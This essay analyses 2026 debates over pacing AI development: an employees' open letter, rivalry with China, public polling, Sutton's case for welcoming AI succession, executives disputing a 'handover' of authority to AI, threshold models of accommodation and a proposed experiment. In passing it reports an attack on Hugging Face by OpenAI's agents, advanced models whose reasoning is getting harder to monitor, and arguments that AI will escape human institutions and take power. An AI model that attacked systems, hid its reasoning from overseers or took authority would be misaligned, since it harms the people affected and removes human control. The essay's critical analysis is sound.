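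People also disagreed about who was responsible for the lack of political support. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, wrote in the comments on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped. One commenter replied that developers help create that will, and that Amodei should tell the public a pause is possible and desirable. Both could be right, since support may have been weak in early 2026 partly because the people who knew the most about AI had described a pause as unrealistic.

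In the post explaining the change, Anthropic still called effective government action on AI safety "both necessary and achievable". According to Axios, in June it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Its November training delay, described earlier, did not depend on its rivals doing the same.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

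They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later.

The signatories were also a minority of the people building AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a count of 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of the employees LinkedIn listed), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2%). Senior people were more likely to sign. Some non-signers may not have heard of the letter or may have feared for their jobs.

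The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They gave this as a reason for governments to make it possible to slow down together, whereas Altman had used the claim that nobody could stop AI as a reason to build it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, argued that because nobody is willing to stop alone, people must coordinate to survive. Believing that rivals will keep going can therefore encourage people either to race or to cooperate, depending on whether they think an agreement could work.

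Altman's position had changed by then. Axios reports that he told journalists he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. They gave up little at the time by doing so, because it allowed them to keep building until an international system existed.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He objected to the signatories' talk of realising AI's potential because it presented AI as a good thing that needs a little care rather than as something that could wipe people out. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought stronger wording would have lost signatures. The number of signatures mattered a lot if the aim was to show people in the industry how many colleagues shared their worries.

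### Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

Trump made the argument from rivalry in September 2026, when he told Jensen Huang's audience, "Whoever wins AI wins", The Indian Express reports. David Sacks, while advising Trump on AI, had also called for America to do everything it could "to help our companies win", including removing red tape. When Toscano and Stone showed voters Sacks's statement without his name, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. The argument therefore has some public appeal, even though most people want more regulation.

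Government and industry each used the argument to pass responsibility to others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. Trump refused to slow American companies down because China would gain. A company and a government that reason this way can each wait for the other to act, even if neither believes that advanced AI is inevitable.

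But rivalry did not always lead Trump's administration to favour speed. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government that fears a rival has reason both to build AI quickly and to keep the rival from getting the most capable models. These restrictions affected the release of models more than their development, so they fit the aim of staying ahead.

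Trump's argument seems to have strengthened opposition within his administration to new AI laws, but it did not end attempts to pass them. According to The Indian Express, senators were considering proposals that would make developers demonstrate their safety measures and, in the most serious cases, let courts block a release. Barack Obama urged Democrats to put AI regulation at the centre of their policies.

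Politicians may also resist AI rules to protect share prices. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI. A president who wants share prices to rise would have a motive to oppose a slowdown in AI development even if China had no AI industry, and listeners could not tell from public speeches about China which motive mattered more.

### Jobs, electricity bills and security incidents

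Public opposition may have lasted because people had immediate reasons to worry about AI. Someone worried about electricity bills, for example, can oppose a data centre without having a view on superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Its full results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 38% of all respondents expected AI to affect household costs such as electricity and water negatively, while 14% expected a positive effect.

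The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot have influenced Annenberg's survey, which ended in March 2026, or YouGov's second poll, which ended on 1 June, because OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July. Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find long-hidden security flaws might have affected YouGov's results, but not Annenberg's.

The attack probably affected the employees' letter, which appeared a week later. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, because it worried that AI would soon build its own successors. The attack therefore seems to have added urgency to an existing concern in the industry.

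The prospect of profit could explain much of what AI companies did. A company that expected large profits might keep developing AI even if it thought a joint halt was possible, and cite its rivals because that sounds better than citing profit. Anthropic at least described what it would do differently if its rivals were further behind or more careful. That makes its stated reason easier to check, because outsiders could see whether it kept its promise if either happened.

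Inevitability claims seem to have affected builders more than the public, but this may partly reflect the kind of evidence available. Altman, Kaplan and the signatories explained their reasoning, while pollsters mostly recorded what people wanted. If many people had decided not to join a campaign because they thought AI was unstoppable, these polls would not have shown it. The belief is also easier for builders to act on, because they can continue work they are already paid to do, while members of the public would have to give up on something they care about.

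### Resistance that never happened

Polls cannot show how many people would have opposed AI if nobody had called it inevitable. Suppose fears about jobs raised support for regulation by ten percentage points between two polls, and claims of inevitability lowered it by ten. The two polls would give the same result, and the claims would appear to have had no effect. The results would also match if the claims had angered people and raised support by five points while other news lowered it by five.

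Support for regulation could even rise because people had given up on stopping AI. Someone who once wanted a ban might decide that a ban was hopeless and ask for safety tests instead. Both before and after changing her mind, she would tell Annenberg that the government had done too little. A pollster would notice the change only by also asking about a ban.

Comparing countries would not easily show how these claims affected resistance, because executives' claims about AI spread across borders, and countries also differ in their politics, labour markets and use of AI. No one seems to have measured how often people heard such claims from 2023 to 2026, or how many believed them. Researchers who count the laws that legislators passed and the letters that employees signed would also miss any bills that nobody drafted because a slowdown seemed impossible.

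## Whether people are readier to accommodate the AI that prevails

A legislator who has given up on slowing AI has not yet decided to take orders from it. People often run together three beliefs about the future of AI:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI.
2. A particular AI system will gain power over people.
3. I should adjust to that system now.

An accountant, for example, might expect advanced AI, think one company's system will end up deciding which small firms get loans, and have begun to arrange her clients' books the way she guesses that system will favour.

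Her expectation that advanced AI is coming does not by itself support her prediction about loans. Banks would have to give the system that job, or the system would have to seize it, and regulators would have to allow this. One company's system would also have to beat its rivals, since otherwise several systems might judge the same client differently. People can expect advanced AI without giving way to it. For example, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's course, thinks people cannot stave off superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready for it.

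Even if the accountant is right about the loans, adjusting now may be a mistake. Suppose three systems are equally likely to prevail. Learning what one of them favours takes her 40 hours, and saves her 100 hours later if that system wins and nothing if it loses. Her expected saving is about 33 hours, less than the 40 she would put in, so she should wait. If she were 50% sure of the winner, the expected saving would be 50 hours and she should start, unless she could learn just as easily later. She might also achieve more by spending the 40 hours campaigning for a right to have a person review every refused loan. She should adjust now only if she is fairly sure which system will win, gains something by starting early, and has no better use for the time.

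### Sutton's case for welcoming succession

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI will inevitably take over from humanity and that people should feel good about it. He gave his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
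3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented.

The first three steps are about whether somebody will build advanced AI, and they depend on the idea that only a united humanity could stop it. The restraint on human cloning is some evidence against that idea.

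In his fourth step, Sutton infers that superintelligence, once it exists, will gain power. This fits the relations between people and other animals, since people decide what happens to gorillas, but it fits human societies much less well. Voters and shareholders often pass over the cleverest candidate, and an employee can't take over a company through brilliance alone. AI systems might stay inside human institutions, as employees do, but Sutton assumes that they will escape.

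Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it includes augmented people. Elon Musk has warned that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he backs technology to boost the human brain so that people keep an advantage. If that worked, people would still be in charge, but Sutton could count it as succession.

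Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises, so the interview did not test them. He questioned the advice that came next, which was to think positively about succession. Sutton gave several reasons for it:

- People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort.
- From the point of view of the universe, it would be a major transition, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that somebody designs.
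- Humanity's record is poor, so people should be open to change.
- Most people have little influence over the future anyway, and humans should not feel entitled to control it because they were here first.

Sutton allows that succession could go well or badly, and he does not claim that it is good because it is inevitable. He is right not to, because an outcome can be certain and still bad, as when a doctor knows that a patient will die. Someone who came to like succession only because it seemed certain would be rationalizing, in the sense that Kay and Laurin studied. The case for welcoming it therefore depends entirely on Sutton's other reasons.

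The scientific achievement is a weak reason, because splitting the atom was also a great achievement and it led to the burning of cities. The size of the transition is also a weak reason, since the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs began a new stage of life on Earth too. In contrasting copying with design, Sutton assumes that people will understand what they design. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI has said researchers may find it harder to monitor AI by reading its written reasoning, because advanced models do more of their computation without showing it.

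Patel responded to the point about humanity's record by saying that a Russian in the 1900s could rightly think the tsar was governing badly and still want to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind before joining them. Sutton also suggested that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would have been comfortable handing them the future because of that kinship.

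The point about entitlement is harder to answer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, tried in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in the student publication The Harvard Salient, reports that he thinks people should keep control because they built society and civilisation. The writer objects that Ball did not explain which human values make this worth defending. Having built something does give people only a limited claim to run it for ever.

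Amodei has a better reply to Sutton, though he was answering someone else. He argues that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that people should refuse to give up self-determination even if the promise is true. On this view, people are entitled to govern themselves because they live under the decisions, whether or not they arrived first or decide well. Someone who cares only about the quality of decisions will not accept this, because they disagree with Amodei about values rather than about AI.

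Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if succession will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who do not want it. He could reply that each person might freely choose to use AI or merge with it, and that succession would result from those choices. But as more people did so, those who refused would find it harder to earn a living, which would make their choice less free.

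### Whether people could surrender authority

Ball's lecture was mainly about what he calls the "silent consensus", a common expectation in the AI industry that humans will lose their primacy. He describes how this could happen without anyone wanting it in the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, and makes clear there that he is not speaking for the company. In his example, a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its competitors, even those whose staff use AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If the same happens throughout the economy, competition leads people to give up control of commerce.

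In November several executives argued publicly about giving up control to AI. Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should limit AI progress, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. Later that month Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Altman mostly warned against choosing to give up control, whereas Wang feared that people would lose the ability to choose. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang thinks AI could make nearly every field move too fast for humans to understand or monitor.

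On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and notes that Anthropic disputed it. The view attributed to the employees is both a prediction and a recommendation. Ball told Axios that the idea of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who held it thought it was good. He works for a competitor and gave no figures, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the view is at Anthropic.

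Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said governing by AI would be a terrible idea. He distinguished that from letting AI complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

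The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he did not address his own earlier remarks. Late in 2024 he had forecast a future in which AI systems lead and people take their orders. In February he said that people would want to hand some safety-critical cases over to AI. Neither remark contradicts his denial outright, because turning over a safety-critical case can mean turning over only a task, and he could predict AI leaders without endorsing them. But the remarks show that the line between tasks and authority is hard to draw. A system that assigns a nurse her shifts and decides when she may go home is doing a task for the hospital, but it also has power over her.

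None of the three executives argued that it was impossible for people to surrender authority. They and Ball described people doing so by choice, through loss of ability and because of competition, and each would need a different remedy. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. It suggested basing the limits partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such limits would help most with Wang's problem, since people are more likely to keep control of a system they can understand. They would do less to stop managers from handing decisions to systems below the limit.

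According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI wrote in the same essay that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 OpenAI's founders had stressed how hard superintelligence would be to stop. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI can refuse to build something that others will build. But the promise means little unless someone other than OpenAI decides when humanity would be losing control.

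The exchange also gives a reason to doubt that talk of a handover makes people readier to accept one. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's competitors privately worry that such talk increases political opposition. Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" is a terrible sales pitch. If these executives expected people to accommodate AI once they heard it would prevail, they would have no reason to worry.

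### How far accommodation could spread

A manager in Ball's example may hand decisions to AI only after enough competitors have done so. The share of competitors she waits for is her threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds to explain how two groups with almost the same attitudes can behave very differently.

Suppose an AI system is spreading among 100 people. Ten will accommodate it regardless of what others do, 20 will do so once 15% of people have, 30 once 35% have, and 40 once 70% have. The first ten make up only 10%, so no one else accommodates it.

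Now suppose that talk of inevitability makes people readier to join in. A person who waits to see what 35% of her colleagues do may be using them as evidence that the system is here to stay, and a confident executive gives her some of that evidence in advance. The table shows what happens if every threshold above zero falls by the same amount:

| Fall in thresholds | New thresholds | How accommodation spreads |
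|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 35%, 70% | Stops at 10 people |
| 4 points | 11%, 31%, 66% | Stops at 10 people |
| 5 points | 10%, 30%, 65% | 10, then 30, then stops at 60 |
| 10 points | 5%, 25%, 60% | 10, then 30, then 60, then all 100 |

A fall of four points changes nothing, but a fall of five brings in 50 people. Nobody else joins until the fall reaches ten points, when everyone else does. A survey that found a small change in attitudes would therefore be little help in predicting how much behaviour would change. Nobody has measured people's thresholds for accommodating AI, so nobody knows whether a real population is close to such a jump.

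A temporary fall in thresholds could also have a lasting effect. Suppose thresholds fall by five points, accommodation reaches 60%, and then people stop believing the executive and their thresholds return to 15%, 35% and 70%. Accommodation stays at 60% because that is still above the threshold of everyone who has joined. Battiston and his colleagues found that a speech's effect on opinions had disappeared after two months, but behaviour that spread in the meantime might have persisted.

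The same jump can happen without any change of attitude. If an employer orders five of the 40 most reluctant people to use the system, 15 people accommodate it from the start. That is enough for the next 20 to join, and the resulting 35 are enough for the next 30, so the total stops at 65. Someone who saw it rise from 10 to 65 after a famous executive's speech might credit the speech, even though the employer's order caused the rise.

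People also respond to the views others express in public, and social pressure can lead people to express views they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. A consultant who praises her firm's AI system in meetings because her boss likes it, but privately thinks it does harm, is falsifying her preference. Her colleagues count her as a willing supporter, and some may join in as a result. If she uses the system but complains about it openly, she is accommodating it without falsifying her preference.

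Ball makes a similar-sounding claim, that people in AI companies whisper about the end of human primacy or leave it unsaid. But they would be hiding a prediction, and they may dislike what they predict. Amodei said he would publicly advocate a handover if he believed in one, as he has done with other unpopular views. His record makes this somewhat more credible, though an executive who did want a handover would have good reason to deny it a week after his company went public.

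### Using AI without trusting it

The nearest evidence on accommodation comes from people who use AI although they distrust it. Many Americans do. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,562 adults, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another of 1,397 about a year later:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
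| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Trust its information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| Think the government is not doing enough to regulate it | 69% | 74% |

Use of AI rose while opinion of it got worse. AI's usefulness is a simpler explanation for this than accommodation, in which people give in to a technology they dislike because they expect it to prevail. A student who thinks chatbots are bad for society and often wrong can still use one to find a starting point for an essay, then check its answers, whether or not she believes advanced AI is inevitable.

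The details mostly support the simpler explanation. In 2025, 43% of people who used AI tools very often trusted the information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used them. This is consistent with people using AI more when they find it reliable, although using it could also build trust. Still, 55% of the very frequent users trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. The question was about the accuracy of information, so someone who gave that answer may have been a careful user with no objection to AI.

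Americans are also much less willing to take orders from AI than to use it. In 2026, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% were willing. When asked about an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the AI and a human involved, and only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone. These questions were hypothetical, and people who need a job may accept an AI supervisor even if they say they would refuse one. Still, the answers don't suggest that using AI has made most people ready to accept its authority.

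One result from 2025 looks more like adjustment to a future people expect. Among employed adults, 39% said they were learning new skills so that AI could make them more productive at work, but only 27% used AI at work sometimes or very often. So at least one worker in ten was learning these skills while using AI at work rarely or never. Some may have been preparing for systems they expected to become powerful, but others may just have been beginners or had employers who sent them on a course.

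In October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Sarah Kreps and three colleagues ran a survey experiment to examine more closely why people support AI they distrust (described in Dolan, 2023, *The “trust paradox” of AI*). They asked 1,008 Americans about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, and varied features of each technology, such as how much it decides without a person. Support was higher than trust, and the gap was widest for police surveillance. People preferred that humans and machines share decisions rather than either having full control.

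Kreps and her colleagues linked support for AI among distrustful people to the beliefs that it works well, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that later versions will be more trustworthy. These beliefs all fit the explanation that people support AI because they find it useful. The researchers also linked support to the fear of missing out, which is closer to a threshold because it depends on what others are gaining. But someone can fear missing out on a good thing without expecting it to have power over them. People who already support a technology may also worry more about missing out on it, so the link does not show whether the fear or the support came first.

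### An experiment on accommodation

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether expecting an AI system to prevail makes people accommodate it. To do so, researchers would have to change what people expect while keeping the system equally useful. An experiment could work like this:

1. Recruit about 4,000 employed adults and let each of them try two AI assistants, A and B, that perform equally well.
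2. Give each person one of four texts at random. One is about an unrelated subject. Another says that advanced AI is certain but names no system. A third adds that A will come to run much of working life. The last makes the same prediction about A but explains how a law could prevent it.
3. Offer everyone an hour of training in A, an hour of training in B, or a small payment.
4. Pair people up for a task with a bonus, and let each person say whether A or a human referee should decide how to split it, after telling them that both are equally fair and accurate.
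5. Ask half of each group to rate A under their own names, where other participants can see the ratings, and the other half to rate it anonymously.

If people accommodate AI only because it is useful now, the four groups should make similar choices. If believing that advanced AI is coming is enough to make people accommodate it, those who read that it is certain should choose training more often than those who read the unrelated text, but should not favour A over B. If accommodation depends on expecting a particular system to gain power, only those who read about A's future should favour A. Comparing the last two texts would show whether it matters that people could still prevent that future.

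The choice of referee is better evidence of deference than the choice of training. A person who expects A to run her workplace has a sensible reason to train in it, since the training will be more useful if she is right. Letting A decide a bonus brings her no such benefit, so if more people choose A as referee after reading that it will prevail, they are deferring to its expected power. If people rate A higher under their own names than anonymously, and the gap is wider among those who read about A's future, that would be evidence of preference falsification.

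With about 960 people in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 36% in the share who choose A as referee. They would also need to ask participants how much they believed the texts, and afterwards disclose to everyone that they had invented the prediction about A. They could quote Sutton and Wang instead, but the two men differ about much more than whether the outcome is certain.

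The researchers could measure thresholds by running the experiment in several sessions and telling each new group the true share of an earlier group that chose A as referee. The shares would vary between sessions, so the researchers could see how many more people choose A when told that 60% of an earlier group did than when told that 10% did. With enough sessions, they could estimate whether a small fall in thresholds would leave accommodation unchanged or cause a jump like the one from 10 people to 60.
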